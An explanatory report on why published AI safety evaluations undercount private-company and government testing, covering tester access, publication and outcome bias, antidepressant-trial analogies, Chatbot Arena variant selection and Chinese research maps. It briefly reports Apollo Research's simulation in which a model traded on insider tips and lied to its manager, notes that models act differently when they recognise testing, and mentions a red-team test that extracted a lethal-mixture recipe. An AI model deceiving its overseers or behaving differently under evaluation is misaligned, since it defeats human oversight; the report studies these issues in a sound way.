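# Why published AI safety evaluations underrepresent private-company and government testing

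## Who tests AI models for safety, and where the results go

A safety evaluation of an AI model is a structured test of whether the model can do something harmful, whether it tends to, or whether the safeguards around it hold. AI companies, specialist firms, nonprofits, government institutes and universities all run these tests. The results that readers can find are mostly in academic papers, plus some long reports that companies publish alongside their products. The testers with the best access to the strongest models publish little by comparison. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI developers, notes that most third-party assessments rely on public information and on products anyone can use.

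Secrecy explains part of this. Another part is duller: different tests need different versions of a model, and only some testers can get them.

### What the tests measure

Nobody can run an experiment to see whether a chatbot could help an amateur make a biological weapon. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, describes a proxy test of whether the model can help someone pass a multiple-choice exam on how to synthesize a pathogen. To build a good exam, testers have to work out which steps stop most amateurs, write questions about those steps, and decide what score would be alarming. Developers set this threshold some way below the level they fear, because they cannot test continuously and the model may improve between tests.

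The value of the test then depends on how well the proxy measures the dangerous ability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are large AI developers, warns that a quiz about pathogens may measure general microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon. Better proxies require more resources. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, described a range of them in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), published under its earlier name. Question sets give a broad but shallow first assessment, and experts then spend time probing the model. The institute also planned studies of how much a model helps people with a harmful task compared with existing tools such as internet search, and tests of AI agents, which are systems that use tools and act with little supervision. All of these can serve as dangerous-capability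 evaluations, which test whether a model could materially help with serious harm.

A safeguard test measures how much work it takes to get a forbidden answer out of a model trained to refuse. The testers are called a red team because they play the attacker. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes one such test, on a chatbot the reporters agreed not to name. The chatbot eventually supplied a shopping list and a recipe for making a lethal mixture at home.

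Other tests examine a model's tendencies, which researchers call propensities. Apollo Research, a British organization that studies deception by AI systems, simulated a stock-trading company and put a language model in charge of the portfolio. The model was told that insider trading was illegal, then received messages about looming bankruptcy and a tip about a coming merger. In most runs it traded on the tip, and it frequently lied when its manager asked about inside information. UK AISI, which showed the demonstration to governments in 2023, cautioned that a single staged example gives no estimate of how often a model would do this in real use.

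*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) explains that testers need evidence of both a model's capabilities, which show what harm is possible, and its propensities, which bear on how likely that harm is. Propensities are probably harder to measure. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries, that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested and behave differently during tests.

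The access a tester needs depends on the type of test. Safeguards should be off for a capability test, since a refusal hides whether the model could have answered, but on for a safeguard test, as they would be for customers and criminals. When testing a model's tendencies, it helps to read the reasoning the model writes out before it answers, which companies do not always show.

### Four kinds of tester

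Internal testing is the safety evaluation that a company runs on its own models. Staff can test a model before it is finished, remove its safeguards, examine its training data and repeat a test as often as the budget allows. They also have access to models that nobody outside has, since the leading companies use more capable systems internally than the ones they sell, as Bengio and colleagues point out. Staff typically test a model's capabilities first. If it crosses a threshold, they add safeguards and test whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The company owns the findings and does not release much of what its staff learn.

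Outside testers are organizations that are neither the developer nor a government, such as Apollo Research and METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems work on their own. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers bring in these groups to check the company's own tests, to try different methods, or to supply expertise the company lacks. In the last case, the outside group designs tests for the company's internal use, so a public report may never have been planned.

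How much these testers can see depends on the developer. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels. With black-box access, a tester sends prompts and reads replies. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access is full access, including the ability to retrain the model. Invited testers mostly get black-box access, sometimes with the model's written reasoning or a "helpful-only" version that does not refuse requests, and usually for days rather than weeks.

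Developers have good reasons to limit testers' access. A tester who has a model without its safeguards and knows how its filters work has much of what an attacker would want, and supervising outsiders takes staff time. The Forum advises giving assessors only the minimum information they need. Charnock and colleagues reply that limited access produces false negatives, in which tests miss dangerous abilities, and that other industries already manage the risk of leaks with temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and similar controls. Their argument seems stronger when a test is meant to rule out a danger, because a tester with a few days and black-box access can show that a model is dangerous but is badly placed to show that it is safe.

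Government testers can draw on knowledge that companies may lack, including classified knowledge of weapons and attacks. In the United States, testing is done by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit housed at NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. NIST's announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that developers frequently provide models with reduced or removed safeguards, that some of the models are unreleased, and that the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Public reports on government tests are uncommon, and Brundage and colleagues identify UK AISI as a relatively open exception. China also has testing before launch, much of it for politically or socially forbidden content.

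University researchers and others working without a developer's invitation test models that are publicly available. Often they test the public product, where guardrails hide what the model could do and query limits can leave too few runs for a firm statistical result. They can also test open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A graduate student with enough computing power has white-box access to these models, which is more access than METR or UK AISI usually gets to closed ones.

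Ordinary access is sometimes better for testing than special access. Some safeguards belong to the company's platform rather than to the model, such as monitoring meant to detect a customer who splits a harmful job into innocent-looking pieces across several accounts. Brundage and colleagues note that giving testers special treatment would spoil a test of such controls. An academic with an ordinary account can test them properly, though perhaps only by breaking the company's terms of use. Academics' careers also depend on publishing, so their findings have a good chance of becoming public.

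### From a test to the public record

Suppose a developer invites an outside tester to examine a model shortly before launch. The tester removes the safeguards and gives the model 100 hard questions about laboratory work. It gets 83 right, and the developer's threshold for concern is 85. Several things have to happen before the public can read about this result.

Developers sometimes update a model while outsiders are still testing it, which can invalidate the scores already collected. Findings about the replaced version may be logged but never published.

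After a test, someone has to write up the results, and the first reader is usually the developer. A report for outsiders has to be longer than a memo to engineers who know the model. In its guidance *What information should AI evaluators share?*, ISED, the Canadian government department behind the country's AI safety institute, asks evaluators to state the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty in the result and any conflict of interest. Writing this up is extra work that the contract may not cover. Sometimes testers write two versions. For a 2026 study of AI agents inside four large companies, METR prepared a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve the use of non-public evidence, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of the announcement.

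The results then need clearance from lawyers, communications staff or security officers. Outside testers usually work under confidential, individually negotiated contracts that set who may publish what. METR's earliest tests of commercial models were informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements, and *Clarifying METR's auditing role* states that METR had neither a right nor a duty to disclose what it found. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's later report on GPT-5. METR disclosed this condition at the top of the report and said it applied to none of its other reports on the same site. Lucas Sato of METR listed the cuts, which included some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and said they changed neither the conclusions nor the tone.

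Under METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by codename. METR shares its methods and test tasks more freely among its staff and eventually publishes much of that work. Readers can therefore learn a good deal about how METR tests without learning what a particular test found. Other testing organizations probably make a similar distinction.

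Government testers have their own reasons for withholding results. According to UK AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, the institute cannot release all its results because they often contain sensitive material. Withholding some of this material plainly protects the public. ISED advises evaluators not to publish question sets that amount to instructions for weapons, or working methods for defeating safeguards. It also advises them to keep part of any test private, because a published test can end up in the next model's training data, giving it the answers. When the international network of government testers discussed what evaluators should share, UK AISI recorded it as an open question.

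Brundage and colleagues accept that such hazards justify some omissions, but think they fall far short of explaining all the gaps. They also point to a less respectable reason: testers need the developer's goodwill to see the next model, and may soften or drop findings to avoid losing it. This argument rests on incentives and would be hard to check from outside, because a softened report looks much like one whose findings were mild to begin with.

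If the laboratory result is published, it most likely appears in a system card, also called a model card or model report. The developer writes this report, decides what to include, and publishes it with the model. It describes how the company tested the model and gives some basic facts about training and known limitations. Some cards name the outside testers and explain what they did. Others mention unnamed external experts and leave out the method, so a 100-question test might be reported in one sentence saying that the model stayed below the threshold. That sentence would be true, but it would leave out the uncertainty in the result. By ISED's arithmetic, a model that gets 83 questions out of 100 right could plausibly score anywhere from 74 to 89 on similar sets. Since the threshold is 85, the test has not settled whether the model is over it. If the company cancels the launch and keeps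 the model for its own staff, it may not publish a card at all.

Even when a company publishes a test result, the result is still hard to find. People who compile the literature tend to search for papers, and a paragraph deep inside a company's PDF has no title, abstract or index entry of its own.

### Destinations other than publication

Unpublished results are usually still shared with someone. ISED separates three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments and oversight organizations, and developers, who may need every detail of a weakness to fix it. Results of safeguard tests naturally go to the developer first. UK AISI's red team passes what it finds to the companies, and Xander Davies, who leads the team, told reporters that they "try to fix it, report something back to us". UK AISI says this work has two purposes, to help developers strengthen their systems and to inform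 governments. By the time anyone considers publishing a finding, the developer may have fixed the weakness and the finding may seem out of date.

Results from a developer's own tests often go into an internal file, and the company uses them to decide whether to release a model, delay it or add safeguards. Other results go to a regulator. The European Union's AI Act and a California law on frontier AI both require companies to share some information about risks, and officials can receive more detail than the public does. Results from government tests may go into a classified archive. CAISI's agreements let evaluators from across the US government take part, so several agencies may have access to a result that the developer's own engineers cannot read in full if they lack the clearance.

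## How selective publication distorts counts and results

Many results stay with developers, regulators or archives, so a count of published evaluations covers only a non-random sample of the testing done. Coverage bias arises when some testers, models or risks appear in the public record more often than others, regardless of what the tests found. Outcome bias arises when a finding affects whether it is published. A record can have severe bias of one kind and none of the other, and correcting for each requires different information.

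### Coverage bias

The number of published tests depends on how many tests are run and what share of them are published. Suppose country A runs 200 safety tests and publishes 30% of them, while country B runs 300 and publishes 5%. Readers see 60 tests from A and 15 from B, so A appears to do four times as much testing as B when it actually does two-thirds as much.

The ratio of the published counts is the ratio of tests run (2 to 3) times the ratio of publication rates (6 to 1). In this example, the difference in publication rates affects the published counts more than the difference in testing does. If Country B doubled its testing to 600, it would still publish only 30 reports, half of Country A's total.

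Dividing the number of published tests by the publication rate corrects for this, so B's 15 published tests at a rate of 5% imply 300 tests in total. But outsiders rarely know the publication rate, and when the rate is low, a small error in it changes the estimate greatly. If B's true rate were 3%, the same 15 reports would imply 500 tests, and at 7% they would imply about 214. An error of two percentage points hardly matters for A, whose 60 reports would imply about 214 tests at 28% instead of 200 at 30%.

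Selective publication can also distort which risks a company appears to prioritize. If a company ran 100 tests for biological weapons risks and 100 for offensive language, but published 5 of the former and 60 of the latter, it would appear to outsiders to focus mostly on offensive language.

Coverage bias can also distort the results, even if testers decide what to publish without looking at the results. Suppose universities run 100 tests on open-weight models, get 40 worrying results, and publish a random 80% of the tests. Companies run 400 tests on their own models, also get 40 worrying results, and publish a random 5%. On average, the public record then contains 80 university tests with 32 worrying results and 20 company tests with 2. A reader who pools them finds worrying results in 34% of the published tests, compared with 16% of all 500 tests. Keeping the two groups separate would fix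 the problem, but only for a reader who knows who ran each test and on which model.

### Outcome bias

Suppose a single tester runs 100 tests, of which 20 have worrying results. The tester publishes half of the 80 reassuring results and a tenth of the 20 worrying ones, so readers see 40 reassuring results and two worrying ones. Even if every published result is accurate, the visible rate of worrying results is 2 in 42, or about 5%, when the true rate is 20%.

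A body that wants to expose a rival's models might publish a tenth of its 80 reassuring results and half of its 20 worrying ones. Readers would then see eight reassuring results and ten worrying ones, so about 56% of the published results would be worrying, compared with 20% of all the results. The direction of the bias depends on the publisher's motive, so no standard discount will correct all published AI results. A developer with a product to sell has a reason to prefer reassuring results, while a security firm that sells defenses, or an academic who needs a striking paper, has a reason to prefer worrying ones.

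Outcome bias is easier to follow in odds. The true odds of a worrying result are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. The developer-like tester publishes worrying results at one-fifth the rate of reassuring ones, so the odds among its published results are one-fifth as high, or 1 to 20. Publishing more doesn't make the picture more accurate if the ratio between the two rates stays the same. If this tester doubled both rates, readers would see all 80 reassuring results and four of the worrying ones, and about 5% of the published results would still be worrying.

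Selective publication can make worrying results look rarer than they are even when everyone acts in good faith. Worrying results are more likely than reassuring ones to contain hazardous details, so withholding results out of caution lowers the published rate of worrying ones, just as withholding them for public relations would.

### The antidepressant trials

Measuring outcome bias requires a complete list of tests, including unpublished ones. AI has no such list, but medicine has had a few. *Prying Open the File Drawer* (Sparks, 2009) recounts how the psychologist Robert Rosenthal named the "file drawer problem" in 1979. Rosenthal imagined a worst case in which journals publish only the 5% of studies that find an effect by chance, while the other 95% stay in researchers' drawers.

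Almost thirty years later, Rosenthal co-wrote *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008). The team took 74 trials of 12 antidepressants from the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and searched the journals for each one. The files are close to complete because a company seeking approval for a drug must report all of its mid- and late-stage trials. The FDA also receives the plan for each trial before the trial starts, so a company cannot easily hide a trial or change what it set out to measure.

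The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, or 51%, but 94% of the trials published in journals appeared positive. Journals published 37 of the 38 positive trials. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 were not published, 11 were published in a form that the researchers thought conveyed a positive result, and only three were published as negative or questionable. The average effect of the drugs looked 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data, and the inflation for individual drugs ranged from 11% to 69%.

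Missing trials account for only about half of the gap. If the 11 misreported trials had been reported accurately, 37 of the 51 trials published in journals (73%) would have been positive. Presenting those 11 favorably raised the share to 94%. AI developers can distort safety results in the same two ways, by leaving a test out of a system card or by describing its results too favorably.

Companies had another method, combining trials. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them*, a later analysis of the same 74 trials, found that only nine had never been published. Another 23 had been published, but only in articles that pooled several trials, and most of those articles addressed a question other than whether the drug beat a placebo. Only 5% of the pooled articles reached a negative conclusion, always about safety.

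The 2008 study used the FDA's files to measure the distortion, but it could not establish who was responsible or why. Companies and researchers may have held back disappointing trials, or journal editors may have rejected them.

### Trial registration

If researchers must list every clinical trial in a public register before they enroll a patient, anyone can later check which trials never reported results. If researchers must also name the main outcome in advance, they cannot measure twenty things and present only the one that worked.

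The US Congress ordered a public register of clinical trials in 1997, and ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, but the law covered few trials. In 2005 leading medical journals made registration a condition of publication, and registrations rose by 73% within five months. In 2007 the FDA Amendments Act required sponsors to register nearly all drug and device trials after the earliest phase. It also required them to post results, with fines of up to $10,000 a day for those who did not.

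Registration and reporting improved greatly among trials that led to new drugs. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* (Zou, Becker and colleagues, 2018) examined 142 trials behind 37 neurological and psychiatric drugs. Before the 2007 law applied, sponsors had registered 64% of the trials and posted results for 10%. Afterwards they registered every trial and posted its results, and positive trials were no longer more likely to be published than the others. But only 41 trials fell under the law, and all of them supported drugs that the FDA went on to approve, which are trials that companies and regulators watch closely.

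Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the antidepressant study with 30 trials of four newer drugs. All 15 positive trials appeared in journals as positive. Of the 15 negative trials, seven (47%) appeared as negative, compared with four of 37 (11%) for the older drugs, which the follow-up counts slightly differently from the original study. Published results inflated the newer drugs' effect by about half as much as they had the older drugs'. The researchers thought the new rules had probably played a major part, but lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced much of the change anyway.

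Trials seem much less likely to report a benefit when researchers have to name the main outcome in advance. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 was registered in advance, and 17 showed a significant benefit on the main outcome. All 25 published later were registered in advance, and two showed such a benefit. Twelve of those 25 showed a benefit on some other measure of heart health, which investigators might have presented as the main result if they had not had to name one in advance. Because the study compares earlier trials with later ones, weaker new treatments could explain part of the drop. Unpublished trials probably do not, since researchers publish nearly all trials of this size.

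Compliance is much worse across medicine as a whole. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) found that sponsors had reported results for 64% of the 4,209 trials due under the 2007 law by September 2019, and 41% on time. Delays have continued. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that studies linked to drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 took longer on average to be posted publicly than the legal limit of one year. Researchers also do not always follow their registered plans. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, a systematic review, found that in the median study, the published main outcome differed from the registered one in 31% of trials.

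Enforcement has been weak. By the time of the 2022 antidepressant study, the US government had let more than $5 billion in potential fines go uncollected. The FDA does send warnings, most recently to the companies Duchesnay and Addex in October 2026 (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

In medicine, companies report trial results more reliably than many noncommercial sponsors. In the American data, the odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for industry sponsors as for universities, hospitals and other sponsors outside industry and the federal government. Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026) reports that in France, sponsors had posted results within three years for 69% of private-sector trials completed in 2021, but for only 21% of public-sector ones. In AI safety, companies publish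 little and academics publish a lot. The medical figures suggest that this has less to do with the nature of companies than with what each group stands to lose by not publishing.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

A drug company has to show its trials to a regulator before it can sell the drug. No AI regulator holds a comparable file that covers every safety test behind a model, records the test plans made in advance, and includes the failures. Without such a file, nobody can compare the published AI safety results with all the results, as the antidepressant researchers did for drug trials.

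It is also unclear what a register of AI evaluations would count as a test. Clinical trials are easier to count because each has patients, a budget and a start date. An engineer can run an AI evaluation in a morning, reword the prompts and run it again, which could count as two tests or as one test and a correction. Requiring an entry for every run would fill the register with debugging runs, but letting developers decide which runs were real tests would leave them free to choose what to report, which registration is supposed to prevent.

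Researchers can also choose among many ways to analyze their data. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) examines how safety scores change with the scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools or work in steps. It lists 29 kinds of analytic choice and finds that the scoring method alone can create an apparent safety effect or reverse it. Even two options for each choice would allow more than 500 million different analyses. Preregistration, in which researchers file their plan before they see any data, would limit this freedom, but the paper calls it "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues for it on the same grounds as in medicine, since AI researchers can also stop a study when the results look good or switch to a more favorable outcome.

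Medical journals could push researchers to register their trials because researchers needed to publish in them. *Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, points out that AI research venues do not require preregistration and proposes that they should. This requirement would affect academics, who already publish the most, but it would not cover system cards that companies post on their own websites, which need no editor's approval.

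Safety results also go out of date faster for AI models than for drugs. The FDA approved fluoxetine in 1987, and it is still the same molecule, so a trial result that arrives three years late is still useful to doctors. An AI developer may replace a model within months. Under medicine's one-year deadline for reporting trial results, many AI safety results would arrive after the model was no longer in use.

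In the antidepressant trials, companies and journals both had reasons to prefer positive results, so readers could guess the direction of the bias. That is harder with published AI results, which come from developers, critics, academics and rival governments with different preferences. Some AI results are also hazardous to publish, which is rarely true of a failed antidepressant trial. A register could handle this fairly well by listing each test's date, model and threshold for concern, but not its questions or answers. The lack of anyone to enforce registration seems a bigger obstacle.

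### The best of 27

The best-documented case of selective publication in AI concerns popularity rather than safety. On the public website Chatbot Arena, users type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses these votes to score each model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied about two million of these comparisons and found that some developers privately tested several variants of a model and made only one public.

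In the month before it released Llama 4, Meta had 27 private variants on the main site and 16 more on a separate leaderboard for images. According to the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Meta then made one model public, which ranked second. Google had ten private variants on the main site between January and March 2025. The researchers found none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose own models compete on the site, and they disclosed this.

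Testing many variants raises the published score even when none of them is better than the others. Each score depends on the model's quality and on luck in which users turned up and what they asked. If a developer submits 27 equally good variants, their scores will scatter around the same average, and the luckiest will score highest. If the luck follows a bell curve, the best of 27 should score about two standard deviations above the average (a standard deviation measures how widely scores typically scatter). The advantage should grow quickly at first and then more slowly, from about 0.6 standard deviations for the best of two to about 1.5 for the best of ten and 2.5 for the best of 100.

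Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to the live Chatbot Arena leaderboard. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

The operator, then called LMArena and now Arena, disputed much of the paper. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it argued that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, under a policy public since March 2024. It added that the scores of the identical copies lay within each other's margins of error. That is true, but a developer who keeps the higher score exploits this kind of chance difference.

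LMArena had a better case on the size of the effect. In its own simulation, a developer who tested 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each gained about 11 points. It said that the claim of 100 points or more in *The Leaderboard Illusion* came from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. The paper's text describes simulated votes and gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants, but a summary box gives about 100 points for ten. The box may be left over from an earlier draft.

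The two sides disagree less than they appear to about identical variants. The copies in the Cohere experiment had margins of error of about 21 points. If these are the usual 95% margins, one standard deviation is about 11 points, and the best of 27 such copies would gain a little over 20 points. LMArena's figure of 11 points for 50 copies implies a standard deviation of about five, as one would expect with several times as many votes. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) derives the same pattern for fixed sets of test tasks, where a leaderboard with half as many tasks has about 1.4 times the selection bias.

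The remaining disagreement is about variants that really differ. In its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operator objects that the paper confuses luck with the legitimate benefit of finding the best model, which is part of a benchmark's purpose. This seems right as long as the developer releases the winning variant. Meta did not quite do that with Llama 4. The operator said Meta should have made clear that the listed model was customized to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison 2025), and then added the downloadable version to the site.

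A developer's highest-scoring variant may owe part of its score to luck. New voters don't know the earlier scores, so their votes move the variant's rating back toward its real level, but by then the developer may have announced the higher number. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several variants and receive the results privately, but the site marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until enough new votes come in.

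Variants of one model tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so they are not independent tries. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 related variants call for the same statistical caution as five to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar they are. Since outsiders know neither the number of variants nor their similarity, Yang and Chen calculate how many hidden tries a developer could have made before a published lead lost its statistical support. On one leaderboard, one lead lost support at three or more tries, while another kept it at every number they considered. Of 394 claims that one model beat the next one down, 391 lacked statistical support before any allowance for hidden tries, so selection matters mainly for the few leads that are large enough to have support without that allowance.

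The same effect can occur in a safety test. Suppose a developer has 27 versions of a model, all equally vulnerable, and tries a different random set of 100 attacks on each. On average 20 attacks succeed, with a standard deviation of four. Against the best-scoring version, about 12 attacks will probably succeed, and the developer can truthfully publish that number. A critic who ran the same 27 tests and published the worst result would report about 28. If either tried 100 new attacks on the chosen version, about 20 would succeed.

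## Why papers and databases record mostly academic work

Universities hire and promote researchers largely on their publications, and doctoral students usually need papers to graduate, so academics who test AI models have a career reason to publish their results. In a company, managers can use the result of a safety test to decide about a launch without anyone publishing a paper. This difference produces coverage bias even if academics and companies are equally honest.

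### What universities can test

Much academic safety testing uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a method of scoring the answers. Benchmark makers get citations only if other people can use their work, which gives them a strong reason to publish the questions along with the first results. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety research and consulting organization, describes several benchmarks in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). Tianjin University's OpenEval tests for tendencies such as power-seeking. SALAD-Bench, from the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, has more than 200 questions in categories including cyberattacks and biological and chemical harms.

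Academics can also test public products and open-weight models without a developer's permission. Researchers at Tsinghua University and the company RealAI tried to fool Google's Bard chatbot and OpenAI's GPT-4V with doctored images, and published what they found.

But companies produce over 90% of notable AI models, and developers disclose the least about the most capable ones, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Universities usually can't get unreleased models or versions that lack safeguards, so academic papers rarely cover either. Tests that depend on secret material are also a poor fit for academic work, because reviewers can't check questions they aren't allowed to read.

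Some of the academic share probably reflects who does the testing as well as who publishes. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) cites Nick Corvino's argument in the newsletter ChinaTalk that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money" and few full-time jobs. Corvino thinks the funding system and the rules for nonprofits favor work inside established institutions. If so, China has few independent groups like METR or Apollo Research, and even a complete list of Chinese safety tests outside companies and government would contain a lot of university work.

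### How a literature map is built

Researchers estimate how much safety work exists by compiling literature maps, which are lists of papers or tests that meet a set of rules. Concordia AI has mapped Chinese safety research since 2023. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) maps social-impact tests, drawing on 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. The rules determine much of what each map includes.

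Anyone compiling a record of safety research must first decide what counts as safety. The Chinese term 人工智能安全 covers both AI safety and AI security. Concordia kept to safety, so it left out research on autonomous weapons and on protecting a model's weights, its data and the buildings that house it. It included research on attacks that defeat a model's safeguards, and on the misuse of AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Reuel and colleagues chose seven social impacts, including bias, privacy, carbon emissions and the working conditions of people who label data. They reviewed reports from UK AISI, METR and Apollo Research but left them out because the reports covered other subjects, such as biosecurity. That was reasonable for a study of social impacts, but it means that their dataset of third-party evaluations omits some of the best-known third-party evaluators.

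The compilers then choose which models are in scope. Concordia included only papers on large models or on AI for scientific research. *The State of AI Safety in China* acknowledges that this excludes many safety-relevant papers on smaller models. The rule particularly affects interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, because researchers do much of that work on small models. Reuel and colleagues built their list of models from public sources, including leaderboards and a Concordia report on China. A model too obscure to appear in those sources had little chance of getting into the dataset, and the researchers acknowledge that their method favors well-known models.

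Reuel and colleagues used Paperfinder, a search tool for scientific papers, with queries such as "evaluating foundation models on" followed by a keyword. This works best for papers that use similar English phrases. It could easily miss a Chinese-language article, or a relevant test inside a paper about something else.

Where someone searches can matter as much as the search terms. In November 2026, Concordia AI published *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, a test that the Chinese company DeepSeek had commissioned of its own model. Concordia designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto them. The report came out as a PDF on Concordia's website, so someone who searched only journals and preprint servers, where researchers post papers before peer review, could miss it.

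Many maps also filter for quality. Reuel and colleagues kept only peer-reviewed papers from their Paperfinder search, though they added some papers by hand and searched for leaderboards separately. Peer review can take months, so this filter tends to remove tests of the newest models. Concordia accepts preprints, so its database is more current but includes papers that no reviewer has checked.

These rules can affect the findings as well as the totals. Reuel and colleagues scored each source from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (an evaluation detailed enough to interpret). Third-party evaluations averaged 2.64, and developers' own reports averaged 0.77. Part of this gap probably comes from how the sources entered the dataset. The third-party papers came from searches for evaluations of a specific subject, such as bias, and most had passed peer review. Developers' reports entered the dataset because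 the developer had released a model, and they scored 0 on every subject they skipped.

Academics are also much less thorough when they report on their own models. In reports published at a model's release, academic developers averaged 0.77, industry and nonprofits 0.56, and government bodies 0.36. Thoroughness seems to depend more on whether testers are reporting on their own model than on whether they work at a university.

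Finally, compilers have to assign each paper to a country and a type of institution. Concordia requires a "substantial contribution from Chinese authors", which leaves room for judgment. Researchers at Peking University and WeChat AI, part of the technology company Tencent, wrote a joint paper on hidden attacks against AI agents. One compiler might file it under the university, another under the company, and a third under both.

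### Concordia AI's counts of Chinese research

Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* (2025) reported that Chinese institutions published about 18 frontier safety papers a month in 2024, up from about seven in 2023. A separate database held more than 40 Chinese safety evaluations, including some from at least three government-backed institutions.

Many of the papers are about training models to behave well or making them harder to attack, and don't report a test of any company's product. A company lab could count as a key safety group by publishing three papers on watermarking, which marks text as machine-made, without ever having run a dangerous-capability evaluation. A company that tested every model thoroughly but published nothing would not appear at all.

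The 40 evaluations may be more relevant to readers, but they are only a small part of the testing. By the end of 2024 the Chinese government had registered 302 chatbots and image generators, and each registration required a safety assessment, mostly for forbidden content. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since one published benchmark may cover dozens of models. Still, it seems clear that most of the required testing never became a public evaluation that Concordia could record.

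Even published results may be hard to use. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under China's industry ministry, tests companies' models and announces the results, but it anonymizes most of those results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). For anonymized results, a database can record that a test took place but not which company's model did badly.

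The count of research groups needs the most care to interpret. A group makes Concordia's list if at least one of its researchers was among the last two or three authors on at least three frontier safety papers. Those places usually go to the senior people who guided the work. The list shrank from 13 groups in October 2023 to 11 in May 2024 because Concordia had made its criteria stricter, even though its data showed more groups working on safety. Concordia dropped five groups, merged two at Tsinghua and added four.

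By December 2024 the list had 24 groups, about twice as many as in May. Concordia AI suggested that more Chinese researchers might be making frontier safety their main focus. That may be right, but the list could also have grown because the database, which starts in April 2023, keeps accumulating papers. Going by Concordia's monthly averages, it held roughly 130 papers in May 2024 and 270 in December. If Concordia applied the three-paper rule to the whole database, a professor who wrote one safety paper every six months would have had two by May and three by December, so that professor's group would have joined the list without publishing any faster.

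Company labs on the list rose from two to five, but their share of all groups rose only from 18% to 21%. The two on the earlier list appear to be Microsoft Research Asia, which belongs to an American company, and a ByteDance team whose safety researchers worked in the United States. Readers would learn little from either lab's papers about how a Chinese developer tests its own models in China.

According to EconoTimes, Concordia's July 2026 report counted 57 papers in April 2026, compared with about 36 in June 2025. The report listed 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities. The other eight may not all be at companies, since earlier lists included state-backed labs. Shanghai AI Lab co-authored about one paper in ten.

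The growth in papers is probably real, though the figures cover single months and conference deadlines can bunch papers together. Output more than tripled from the 2024 average, but the list gained only four groups, which is odd because many more should have qualified if the rule hadn't changed. Concordia may have raised the threshold again, or a few large groups may be writing most of the additional papers.

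Concordia now also produces some of the evidence that a map of Chinese testing would include. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter says a second version came out in July 2026. The platform makes more outside testing public, but it also means Concordia is compiling a record that covers one of its own clients, DeepSeek. Concordia says it agreed its fee with DeepSeek in advance and the fee did not depend on the results. That is a sensible protection for that report, but it doesn't settle how a later map should classify the report.

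### Comparing countries

Concordia's count of 57 papers a month is comparable with an American figure only if someone counts the American papers by the same rules. Defining safety more broadly or including small models could easily change a country's total by more than any real difference in effort would.

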